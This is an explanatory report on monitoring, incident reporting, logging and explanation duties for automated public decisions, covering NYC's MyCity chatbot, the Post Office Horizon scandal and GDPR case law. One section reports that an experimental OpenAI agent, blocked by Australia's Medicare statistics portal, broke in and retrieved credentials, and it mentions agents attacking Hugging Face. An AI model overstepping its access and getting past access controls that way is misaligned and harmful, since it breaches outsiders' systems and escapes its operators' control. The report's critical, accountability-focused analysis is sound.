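It is doubtful whether the lost documents would count as a serious incident. A faulty upload form alone does not breach fundamental rights, although concentrating wrong refusals in group B might be discrimination if EU law protects that group. The 15-day reporting period starts only when the provider or the office becomes aware of the incident, and an office with a 3-point alarm is not aware of it. These duties also may not apply to an older scoring tool until August 2030.

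### What practitioners say is missing

Rao and colleagues' report imposes no duties. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers to find out how organisations monitor AI systems and what gets in their way. The report groups monitoring by what it checks:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operations:** whether the service stays up.
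- **Human factors:** how people interact with the system, and whether it is transparent to them.
- **Security:** whether the system is open to attack or misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws and standards.
- **Large-scale impacts:** its wider effects on people.

The rent-support office could do well on functionality and operations even if the form lost documents, because the formula would still calculate correctly and the website would stay up. Monitoring of human factors comes closest to what the applicant needs. It took up a larger share of the discussion in the workshops than in the papers, which Rao and colleagues suggest could mean that it is underexplored.

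Participants also described problems with reporting what monitoring finds. Some did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Others said that incident tracking currently depends heavily on news coverage, which would pick up spectacular failures more readily than 200 quiet refusals a month. Rao and colleagues also cite research showing that the developer of a general-purpose model may not know how people use it unless its customers monitor that use and report back.

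About 200 outside experts from academia and industry attended the workshops, along with staff from more than 10 federal agencies. The findings therefore mostly reflect the views of people who build, run or study AI systems. The number of comments on a problem does not show how common it is.

### MyCity: dividing by the wrong number

New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation launched the MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions, and extended it to city services generally in March 2025. The chatbot does not decide cases, but a person who asks it about cash assistance and gets no answer may never apply, which leaves no refusal on record to show that anything went wrong.

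The technology office monitored the chatbot and produced a weekly report. The office told the city's auditors that the chatbot's answers were consistently more than 95% accurate and that negative feedback was around 2.25% of all responses. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) disputes both figures.

The technology office had calculated accuracy by dividing by the number of prompts it classed as recorded instead of the number of questions people asked. Using all the questions, the auditors calculated accuracy rates of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. At the lowest rate, about 15 in 100 questions did not get an accurate answer, compared with fewer than 5 in 100 by the technology office's count.

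The argument about feedback is an example of the missing-outcome problem. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 respondents clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down". The 50 negative responses were 71% of all responses but only about 2.3% of all the questions, which is close to the technology office's figure. The auditors object that dividing by all the questions assumes that everyone who did not respond was satisfied. Their 71% may overstate dissatisfaction, because people may be more likely to click after a bad answer. If each respondent rated one answer, anywhere from 2% to 99% of answers could have disappointed the person who asked.

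The weekly report for August recorded no inconsistent answers, but the auditors found some by asking the same question more than once. When they asked about putting out a restaurant's rubbish, the chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer the second time. It also gave no useful reply about summer programmes for a "kid 5 year old" but answered in detail when they wrote "5 year old kid". Staff who check each answer once would not notice either problem. The auditors warned that such inconsistency could particularly affect people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language.

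The technology office's monitoring reports for July and August listed several high- and medium-priority problems, and its staff identified 23 questions about government services that the chatbot should have answered but did not. The office said it had fixed some issues, and it added a warning that answers might be wrong. It also pointed out that generative AI does not always produce consistent answers. It rejected the auditors' recommendation of structured testing, saying it already did this, but the evidence it supplied was a one-page summary of a 2023 test.

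### The Medicare portal: 97 days

The technology office could at least see its chatbot's failures each week. In Australia, an AI developer took almost two months to notice that one of its models had broken into a government website.

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it gave the model research questions to answer from published statistics. One was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was working as an agent, meaning it could browse websites and run commands by itself. It went to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*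 reports the deputy prime minister as saying that the portal blocked the model from some information and that the model then found a way in.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

| Australian date, 2026 | Event | Days since the agent got in |
|---|---|---|
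| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, tells the national signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
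| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It began the review after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The size of the review may explain some of the 54 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI explained the next 29 days by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts".

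The first notice was also less complete than the later account. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. In its public statement ten days later, OpenAI listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. Further investigation may have changed the company's view, which would support its argument for checking facts before reporting them. But in the meantime, officials were assessing the incident, which they rated as low impact, based on a reassurance that OpenAI later contradicted.

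On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models and six reports, none of which covered the Australian incident. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the framework puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track". This could give an outside organisation time to fix a flaw, but the public may hear last about the incidents that affect outsiders.

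Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, note that government officials made the incident public. But the government had its own delays. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and its head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The public heard two weeks after the email arrived.

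OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response to it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records, so there may be no individual patients to notify. But patients have to rely on OpenAI and the government for that conclusion.

Article 73 would probably not have applied even in the EU, because OpenAI had not put the model on the market. Another article of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but it is unclear how far that covers a model used only internally. Australia has no specific deadline for such reports yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says the review ordered by the government after the incident asks officials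 to consider time limits but does not create a duty. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

### Should monitoring stay with the operator?

There are good reasons to let operators keep monitoring results private. Engineers can fix a fault faster if they don't have to draft a public statement first. Monitoring data may contain personal information about other people, and Rao and colleagues cite researchers who note that the law can prevent operators from sharing it without consent. Even an incident report without names may contain times and details that identify someone. Publishing a security flaw before it is fixed can help attackers. And if operators had to announce every alarm, they might set their thresholds so high that few alarms went off.

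These reasons apply to raw data and unrepaired flaws. They don't justify withholding the number of people affected once the operator has repaired a fault, or failing to write to those people. In the Medicare case, disclosure was much less likely to help attackers after the portal went offline on 15 September, but the public was not told for another nine days. Keeping the incident from Services Australia did not improve security either, because the agency could not fix a flaw it did not know about. The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI had documented the incident.

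*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a way to open monitoring to outsiders without publishing everything. US agencies already have to keep an administrative record, the documents behind a decision, which a court can review. Caputo would add to this record a dossier on each AI system used in an official action, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. If a software update effectively changed the rule the agency was applying, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. Courts would give more weight to the decisions of agencies that had audited their systems properly. Caputo argues that this would be affordable because an agency could use the same evaluation for many decisions.

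This reuse keeps costs down, but it limits how much the dossier can help one applicant. A lawyer for refused tenants could see from it that the office had set its alarm at 3 points and that approvals had stayed at 48% for months, which might persuade a court to ask why nobody had checked the refusals. To prove that a particular tenant had sent a third document, the lawyer would still need something from that tenant's file or the tenant's own copy of the upload.

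## Logs: what is written down and who may read it

A lawyer for a refused tenant would look first for the tenant's log entry, because the log is the only one of these records that the software makes separately for each decision. Test results and alarm thresholds describe thousands of applications together.

Chappidi and colleagues also distinguish records by how much a person has to do. In passive record-keeping, the software stores times, inputs and clicks as they happen. In active record-keeping, a person types in what the software cannot detect, such as the reason for a decision. The job agency in Barcelona lacked active records because its analysts did not note why they left a candidate out.

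### One log entry

The applicant's entry in the rent-support log might look like this.

| Field | Entry | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 March 2028, 10:42 | Automatic |
| Version of the score | 3.2 | Automatic |
| Documented months of arrears | 2 | Automatic, from the upload form |
| Dependants | 2 | Automatic, from her application |
| Monthly income | €1,100 | Automatic, from her application |
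| Score | 5 | Automatic |
| Staff ID | 118 | Automatic, from the caseworker's login |
| Decision | Refused | The caseworker's click |
| Reason | Blank | The caseworker, if the office asks for one |

An auditor would find no error in this entry. But the upload form lost the third document before the score was calculated, so a log of the score's inputs cannot include it. Only a separate log of the form, with a line such as "3 files received, 2 saved", would show the loss. The company would keep such a log only if somebody had thought of the form as part of the system.

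Filling in the blank field might have helped. If the caseworker had read the applicant's covering letter and typed "claims three months, proof of two", anyone reopening the case would have known where to look. Typing "score below 6" would only have repeated the line above. At one minute for each of the office's 5,200 monthly refusals, typing reasons would take about 87 hours a month, or roughly half a full-time post.

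*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, times and errors are not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who does what, weak oversight, or mistakes that nobody repairs. The applicant's entry, for example, identifies the caseworker but does not show whether she opened the two documents or refused the application after a glance at the 5.

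### Making a log hard to alter

Suppose the office worries that someone might change entries later. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, the 2026 proposal with the invented bank and hospital cases, recommends an append-only log, in which staff can add entries but not edit them. A hash chain makes any edit visible, because the software calculates a code for each entry from its contents and the previous entry's code.

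A simplified version with three scores computes each code by multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the new score and keeping the last two digits.

| Entry | Score | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 × 7 + 7 = 7 | 07 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 × 7 + 5 = 54 | 54 |
| 3 | 8 | 54 × 7 + 8 = 386 | 86 |

If someone changes the second score from 5 to 7, its code should become 56 and the third code should become 00 (56 × 7 + 8 = 400). The stored codes are still 54 and 86, so anyone who repeats the sums can see that the log has changed. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which processes the whole entry and produces a code so long that nobody can feasibly find a different entry with the same code.

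Someone who controlled the whole log could still change an entry and recalculate every later code. Ojewale and colleagues therefore suggest adding digital signatures or sending the codes to an outside service that records when it received them. These additions would make the log about as close to tamper-proof as the office could get it.

The chain protects the applicant from the office rewriting her file after she complains, but it also preserves the mistaken "2". If the office later accepts her third document, it has to add a new entry and leave the old one in place, which gives her a dated record of the correction.

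### The AI Act's rules on logs

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
- helping the provider monitor the system after release;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

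A log kept for these purposes may also help an affected person reconstruct her case, but the article does not list that as a purpose.

The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces from camera footage. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, any input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A wrong match would therefore leave a fairly detailed record. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that the Act prescribes no format or fields for other systems. The rent-support office could argue that a log of times, versions and scores was enough, which would leave the applicant with no recorded "2" to dispute.

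Article 19 covers logs kept by providers, and Article 26 covers those kept by deployers. According to Help Net Security, both must keep their logs for at least six months, although rules for particular sectors may require longer. Providers must also explain to deployers how to collect and interpret the logs.

Six months is short for someone who doesn't know she has a reason to ask. If the office refused the applicant on 9 March, these rules would let it delete her entry in September. Staff who discovered the faulty form in November might find the entries for March's 200 wrong refusals already deleted. The EU also postponed the logging rules, along with other high-risk duties.

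Regulators have the clearest right to read the logs. Under Article 21 of the EU AI Act, a provider must give a competent authority access to the logs it controls if the authority makes a reasoned request. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter from a training course on AI and data protection, explains that regulators can in some cases obtain even a high-risk system's source code, while affected people have narrower rights. The logging articles do not entitle the applicant to her own entry, so she would have to rely on her general right to a copy of her personal data.

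### An audit trail for a language model

Anyone who has the applicant's entry and the rent-support formula can recalculate the 5. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, is harder to check. It may give different answers to the same question, as New York's MyCity chatbot did. The answer also depends on the version of the model, the operator's standing instructions, the documents it can search and the settings that control how much its wording varies. An investigator who has only the question and the answer cannot tell whether a change in any of these caused a mistake.

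Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that covers the model's whole life and joins technical events to decisions by named people or roles.

| Stage | What the trail would record |
|---|---|
| Training the original model | Sources of data, filtering, training runs, conditions of release |
| Choosing a model | Name, version, licence, intended and excluded uses, who is responsible |
| Adapting it | Version of any training data, standing instructions, test results |
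| Approving release | Who authorised it, for which users, and any checks they waived |
| Deployment | Which version ran where and when, its settings and safety filters, who could change or withdraw it |
| Operation | Amount of use, regular checks, complaints, incidents and what staff did about them |

The approvals and waivers are the most unusual part of the proposed trail. Software teams often keep good records of training runs and code, but the reason for releasing a model early may survive only in an email. In the trail, each approval or waiver has its own entry, with the person responsible, the reason and the limits. The rules for a high-risk system could require an approval to appear in the trail before any deployment.

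In the invented case of the bank customer who received unsuitable mortgage advice, the bank's investigators could look up which version of the chatbot was live that day, what instructions it had, and who had approved its release to that group of customers. The proposal also lets organisations verify one another's records without seeing them in full. For example, a model's developer could give the bank a signed reference to an approval and keep the underlying test data private.

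The customer would be more interested in the conversation. To protect privacy, the proposed trail would mostly record facts about an exchange, such as its time and length, rather than the text. The software would store a hash code and perhaps a redacted summary, with a pointer to a fuller log that fewer people could open. Nobody can turn a hash code back into the text, but if the customer had saved the chatbot's answer word for word, an auditor could calculate its code and compare it with the stored one. A customer without a copy would depend on the fuller log. If the bank had deleted that log, the trail might prove only that the chatbot had answered her at a certain time.

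Ojewale and colleagues have built only a small demonstration of part of the design, and they call for studies of how developers, auditors and regulators would use such trails. They also warn that a trail shows the order of events but does not prove that one caused another. Even so, a trail would address a complaint from auditors. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists poor documentation and the lack of effective logging among the main obstacles to auditing AI.

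### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office in Britain had access to much more detailed records than the rent-support office, but they did not protect the people they concerned. Horizon, the accounting system it introduced in 1999, was supplied by Fujitsu and did not use AI. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches under contract, entered their transactions in it. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch, the Post Office often demanded the missing money from the subpostmaster and prosecuted them. Fujitsu was therefore the provider, the Post Office was the deployer, and the subpostmasters were both frontline users and affected people.

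The most detailed records were the audit data. According to a Post Office briefing on a High Court judgment, they were the only source that showed which buttons someone had actually pressed in the branch. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu to retrieve them, and Fujitsu called this an Audit Record Query. The Post Office also had reports and management information that subpostmasters could not see. The public inquiry into the scandal asked Fujitsu for a separate account of what it had supplied, and *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2023) gives that account.

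These records mattered because a typing error, a theft and a software fault could all appear in the branch as the same shortfall, and keystroke data might have helped to tell them apart. A subpostmaster accused of theft needed to get that data from the organisation that was investigating and prosecuting her.

According to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, 555 subpostmasters took the Post Office to the High Court. A Post Office board paper reports that the court found in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019) that the version of Horizon in use from 2000 to 2010 was "not robust", and that there was a "material risk" that bugs had caused shortfalls in branches. The court also found that Fujitsu could edit branch data remotely, under "inadequate" controls. A hash chain could have exposed such edits, but it would not have required anyone to show the data to a defendant.

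The criminal cases took longer. In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 of 42 former subpostmasters whom the Post Office had prosecuted for crimes of dishonesty between 2003 and 2013. The ruling came about 18 years after the earliest of these prosecutions. New Law Journal's *Post Office at fault for miscarriage of justice* (2021) reports that the judges criticised "egregious" failures of disclosure and investigation. In Hamilton's own case, they found nothing to suggest that the Post Office had obtained the audit data during the proceedings. According to Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024), the court quashed the convictions because the defendants could not have had a fair trial and because prosecuting them at all was an affront to the public conscience.

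In July 2025 the public inquiry published the first volume of its final report, which covers compensation and the effects on victims. It puts the number of people prosecuted and convicted at about 1,000 and does not rule out a connection between Horizon and 13 suicides. Eastern Eye's *Post Office scandal linked to 13 suicides, says inquiry* quotes the chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, as saying that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the older system could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". A later volume was to deal with responsibility.

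The police are still investigating possible crimes by those involved. By May 2026 they had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. They aimed to send files to prosecutors by early 2028 but warned that this could take up to five years longer without more staff.

Middle Temple's *Abuse at the Post Office*, a commentary on the appeal, concludes that nobody should assume computerised records are always accurate. The Horizon case is also a warning about who holds such records. The subpostmasters eventually won because a court could examine how the software had behaved many years earlier. That would have been much harder if every log had been deleted after six months.

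### A dead relative's conversations

With a chatbot, the most important record is often the conversation itself. The user normally has it on a phone or in an account, but relatives may not be able to access it after the user dies.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They had found the conversations on his phone and could quote them in their complaint. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a woman in Connecticut whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI. It alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's delusions and that the company had declined to provide his full chat history. Some of his conversations were public only because he had posted videos of them online. Both complaints give only the families' side.

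Like the subpostmasters, relatives without a copy have to get the evidence from the organisation they blame. A court can order a company to hand over relevant records, but the family usually has to sue first, without knowing what the records contain.

OpenAI and other chatbot companies do have a reason to be careful, because people tell chatbots things they might never have told their parents, and often write about friends and partners who are still alive. A company that gave every conversation to the next of kin would betray some of its users. A judge or another independent person could read the conversations first and release only the parts relevant to the death. This would keep the rest private without letting the company decide what was relevant to a claim against it.

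### What 100 practitioners reported

Few outsiders see how organisations keep these records. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. They selected these respondents by screening 400 professionals with software experience, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The respondents came from 21 countries and from sectors such as commerce and finance, and most had no more than five years' experience.

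Some 87% said that their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 47% said that it also kept some records by hand. They gave these reasons for keeping records, and could choose several:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Monitoring or improving the system's performance | 74% |
| Checking that it works correctly, or finding faults | 65% |
| Support | 53% |
| Checking that people use it appropriately | 51% |
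| Monitoring or improving staff performance | 47% |
| Legal and regulatory compliance | 31% |

Organisations in this sample mostly keep records to run their systems, and they use them more often to monitor staff than to comply with the law. Only 11% of respondents had received queries or challenges about their records from outside the organisation. While 41% said they recorded information about the system's users, only 9% said they did so for other people affected by its outcomes. Some of these systems may affect hardly anyone outside the organisation, but where one does, an affected person could ask for the log and find little about herself in it.

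Of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the changes positive. Some said colleagues took documentation more seriously or handled customers' details more carefully.

Almost a quarter of respondents (23) said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed large amounts of information to fit their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. A hash chain would expose these edits, because both sets of changes would remain visible, but it would not expose a false reason that a caseworker chose from the start because it was the quickest to enter.

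The survey relies on respondents' accounts of their own organisations, and its sample came from an online panel. Each of the 23 reported at least one attempt at evasion, so the figure does not show what proportion of employees evade record-keeping. The people affected by the systems were not asked whether the records had ever helped them.

### When the log watches people

Chappidi and colleagues call the wider process "accountability capture". An organisation that has to account for its system reorganises work to produce suitable records, and staff then adjust to what the records contain.

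One example is an employer that uses software to enforce office attendance. Because the law may protect workers from dismissal without cause, the employer documents what the software counts and when it issues a warning. Employees can use that documentation to discover and question the rules, or to get round them by tapping their card at the door and going home, which people call coffee badging. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours, which means recording when people leave as well as when they arrive. Each such change adds to the information recorded about workers.

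The same could happen in the rent-support office. To find out whether caseworkers read the documents, the office might log which files they open and for how long. This would help an applicant whose caseworker had refused her without reading her documents, but it would also give managers a list of the slowest caseworkers. A caseworker who knew this might spend less time on a confusing file, which is the kind that needs attention. Some respondents to the survey described colleagues who had become less active or less focused, and one wrote of an "Orwellian feeling". Chappidi and colleagues note that low-paid and insecure workers, who are disproportionately women and people of colour, face the greatest risk from workplace surveillance.

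The log also holds applicants' personal data. At 10,000 applications a month, it would gain 120,000 entries a year, each with a household's income, dependants and rent arrears. Debt collectors and landlords would find these records useful, and the city might want to search them for another purpose, such as fraud checks. Only 18% of survey respondents regarded data reuse as a concern for their own record-keeping. Chappidi and colleagues treat the low figure as a sign that organisations may not have thought enough about reuse.

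None of this is a good reason to stop logging. The office could bar managers from using the log to rate individual caseworkers, as Chappidi and colleagues also suggest, and let them use it only when someone questions a decision. It could check now and then that the fields still describe the work. It could also record who opens the log, as Ojewale and colleagues propose for exports from an audit trail.

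### Privacy and trade secrets as reasons to refuse

Data protection law tells organisations to record only what they need, use it only for stated purposes and delete it when those purposes end, but a person who wants to challenge an old decision needs the record to still exist. Deleting too much can also make unfairness harder to detect. Chappidi and colleagues mention a British police force's face-recognition system where images of people it did not recognise had been deleted for privacy, which made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

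Privacy is a poor reason to withhold the applicant's own entry from her, because the information is about her and she supplied most of it. Privacy may justify blacking out the caseworker's ID, and it is a good reason to keep her from reading her neighbour's entry.

Some respondents to the survey feared that leaked records would expose trade secrets and help competitors. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* explains that a model can reveal a company's commercial strategy, and that public bodies often refuse to describe fraud-detection systems because people could use the description to avoid detection. The software company might reasonably object to publishing its code, but the applicant doesn't need the code to see that the office counted two documents when she sent three.

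The risk of manipulation also depends on what the system measures. If a fraud detector flagged people who applied late at night, those who knew this could apply at noon instead. But a tenant who knows that the rent-support score counts documented arrears can gain points only by sending proof, and keeping the formula secret would do little to prevent forgery.

Letting regulators read the logs avoids some of these objections, since the law binds them to confidentiality and they can read a log without publishing it. But the applicant would know from the "2" in her entry that a document was missing, which a regulator reading 10,000 entries would not. The office could send her the entry with the refusal letter, leaving out the staff ID. She would then have a copy even if the office deleted its own after six months.

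## Being told: notice and explanation

If the office enclosed her log entry with the refusal letter, the applicant would at least know that the system had counted two months of arrears. Otherwise she has only what the office chose to put in the letter, which may not mention software at all. An organisation can tell people three separate things about an automated decision: that software is involved (notice), how the software treats everyone (a general description), and what part the software played in one person's decision, with the main reasons for the result (an explanation).

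| | What the office might write | What the applicant could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | "We use software to assess applications." | Ask what the software recorded about her |
| General description | The full formula, with the pass mark of 6 | Work out that her three months should give her a 7 |
| Explanation | "You scored 5. We counted 2 months of arrears, 2 dependants and an income of €1,100." | See that a month is missing |

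The general description is this useful only because the formula is short. For a more complex model, the description might be only "we consider your income, household and payment history", and she could not calculate anything from that.

### Notice

People who don't know that software was involved in a decision have no reason to ask about it. *Wenn Künstliche Intelligenz entscheidet*, Ludolf's guide to challenging AI decisions from the German broadcaster ZDF, lists some clues that it may have been, such as a decision that arrives very quickly or a letter that uses words like "scoring".

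People need clues partly because the official information comes too early. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organisations to disclose, without being asked, certain facts about fully automated decisions with significant effects, including "meaningful information about the logic involved". They must do so around the time they obtain the data, so an applicant may have scrolled past the relevant paragraph of a privacy policy weeks before being refused. New York's notice to job candidates also comes before the decision.

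Article 26 of the AI Act is more direct. A deployer that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must inform those people. This duty has been postponed and starts in December 2027 at the earliest.

### Public registers

A public register can give anyone who looks notice that an algorithm is in use and a general description of it. The Netherlands opened a national register of government algorithms in December 2022. Public bodies use it to describe an algorithm's purpose, data and legal basis, and the part staff play in the decision. Britain has a standard template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became compulsory for central government departments in 2024. Each record has a short summary for general readers and a longer part that covers the supplier, the data, the human checks and how to appeal.

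The field on appeals makes the British template more useful to a refused applicant, but only if a record exists. By January 2025 the British site held only 33 records, while the Dutch register, which began as a voluntary scheme, held hundreds. The British requirement does not apply to local councils, so a city's rent-support score might never appear. A missing entry is as hard to interpret as a missing bias audit in New York, because the office may have no algorithm or may not have published a record of it.

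Journalists, researchers and campaigners have more reason to search a register than someone who has just received a refusal. She would have to know that the register exists and work out which entry applies to her letter. The office could solve this by printing a link to the entry in the letter. She could then calculate her score of 7 if the entry gave the full formula, but not if it only listed the factors.

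### What the GDPR lets a person ask for

A register entry is the same for every applicant. To learn about her own case, an applicant can make an access request under Article 15 of the GDPR, as Uber drivers did before taking the company to court in the Netherlands. Ludolf writes that an organisation must answer within a month. It must supply her personal data and, if the decision was fully automated, meaningful information about the logic and the consequences for her.

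A month can be too long to wait for an answer to an access request. If the applicant also has a month to appeal, the answer that would show her the missing document might arrive on the last day. According to Dziennik.pl (2026), a Polish news site, complaining to a regulator does not replace an appeal, and people should track the appeal deadline separately. The same goes for an access request.

Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed.

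Lawyers argued for years over whether these articles create a right to an explanation. Łukasz Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes the two camps, one of which saw only a very limited "right to be informed". The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 of the GDPR's preamble, which is not legally binding.

The word "solely" in Article 22 caused another problem. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. Article 22 does not apply if the employee does more than rubber-stamp the recommendation. An organisation could therefore try to avoid the rules by having a member of staff make the final decision.

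### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The EU Court of Justice dealt with part of that problem in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay debts and sells the scores to lenders. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA supplied the score and a general outline of its method but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

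The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. Otherwise, the borrower would be left without an explanation. The agency would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

The ruling probably covers the rent-support score. The office refuses everyone below 6, so the score determines the outcome even though a caseworker clicks the button. The ruling might not cover her case if the caseworker opened the two documents, read the covering letter and formed an independent view. The log doesn't show whether the caseworker did this, because the reason field is blank.

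An employee's genuine involvement could therefore weaken the applicant's claim to an explanation, perhaps without defeating it entirely. Article 15 requires information about the logic "at least" for decisions under Article 22, and *Transparency towards Stakeholders* suggests that the phrase could extend the duty to some other decisions.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what counts as an explanation

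On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation must contain, in case C-203/22. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog essay on the ruling and related research, describes the case. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing too poor. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The Vienna court that later had to enforce this decision asked the Court of Justice what the agency must disclose, and what happens if it claims a trade secret.

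The EU court answered that the organisation has to explain the method it actually used to reach the decision, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data were used and how. Providing the algorithm or a list of every step in the calculation is not enough, because few people could understand either. The court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. It said the purpose of the explanation is to enable her to challenge the decision.

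An organisation that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person sees. A country cannot pass a law that always puts trade secrets first. These rules would help the applicant if the software company objected to revealing its formula, but the review would add months to a request that should take one month.

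In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are lawful. The proposal would also make clear that a company can rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision instead. This would allow more automated decisions but keep the duty to explain them. The member states' common position on "abusive" access requests could matter more to the applicant. The court treats the right to an explanation as part of the right of access, so an organisation that refused a request as abusive would also be refusing the explanation. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the member states' position is law yet.

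### Two true explanations of the same score

Suppose the office follows the ruling and writes to the applicant. It could truthfully give any of these reasons for her 5:

- Her income is above €1,000. This cost her 1 point, and without the deduction she would have scored 6.
- She has too few dependants. With a third she would have scored 6.
- She has too few documented months of arrears. With a third she would have scored 7.

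She can't dispute her income or family size, so if the office gave only those reasons, she would probably accept the refusal. Only the reason about arrears could lead her to the lost document, and the office should also state how many months it counted. If the letter said only "too few documented months", she might conclude that three months were not enough.

The office can pick an unhelpful reason without being dishonest. Common methods for explaining complex models calculate how far each input moved a person's score away from a reference, such as the score of a typical applicant, so the result depends on who counts as typical.

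| | Months of arrears | Dependants | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 2 (4) | 2 (2) | €1,100 (minus 1) | 5 |
| Typical applicant | 2 (4) | 3 (3) | €1,100 (minus 1) | 6 |
| Typical approved applicant | 4 (8) | 3 (3) | €1,200 (minus 2) | 9 |

She differs from the typical applicant only in having one fewer dependant, so the office would give that as the whole reason. Compared with the typical approved applicant, she loses 4 points on arrears and 1 on dependants but gains 1 on income, so arrears become the main reason. Both calculations are correct, but only the second would help her.

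SmarterArticles also reports work by three researchers in Germany showing that a person cannot use the most popular explanation methods to tell whether the decision about her was wrong. For example, any accurate account of how the rent-support score was calculated would confirm the 5, because the mistake is in the data. An explanation helps her if it lets her compare the system's facts with her own. With three inputs, the office could list them all. An organisation whose model uses 300 inputs has to choose, and would do well to begin with the facts that the person supplied and can check.

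She also cannot check whether the office's account is true. A caseworker writing the letter from memory might give a reason that had nothing to do with the score. The log entry protects her against this because an investigator can compare the letter with the values the system used.

Some of her questions might be about the rule rather than the calculation. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, point out that people ask why an outcome is right as well as how the system produced it. The applicant might want to know why the deduction starts at €1,000 for both a single person and a family of five. The software company can't answer that, because the city chose the rule and would have to defend it.

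### Article 86 of the AI Act

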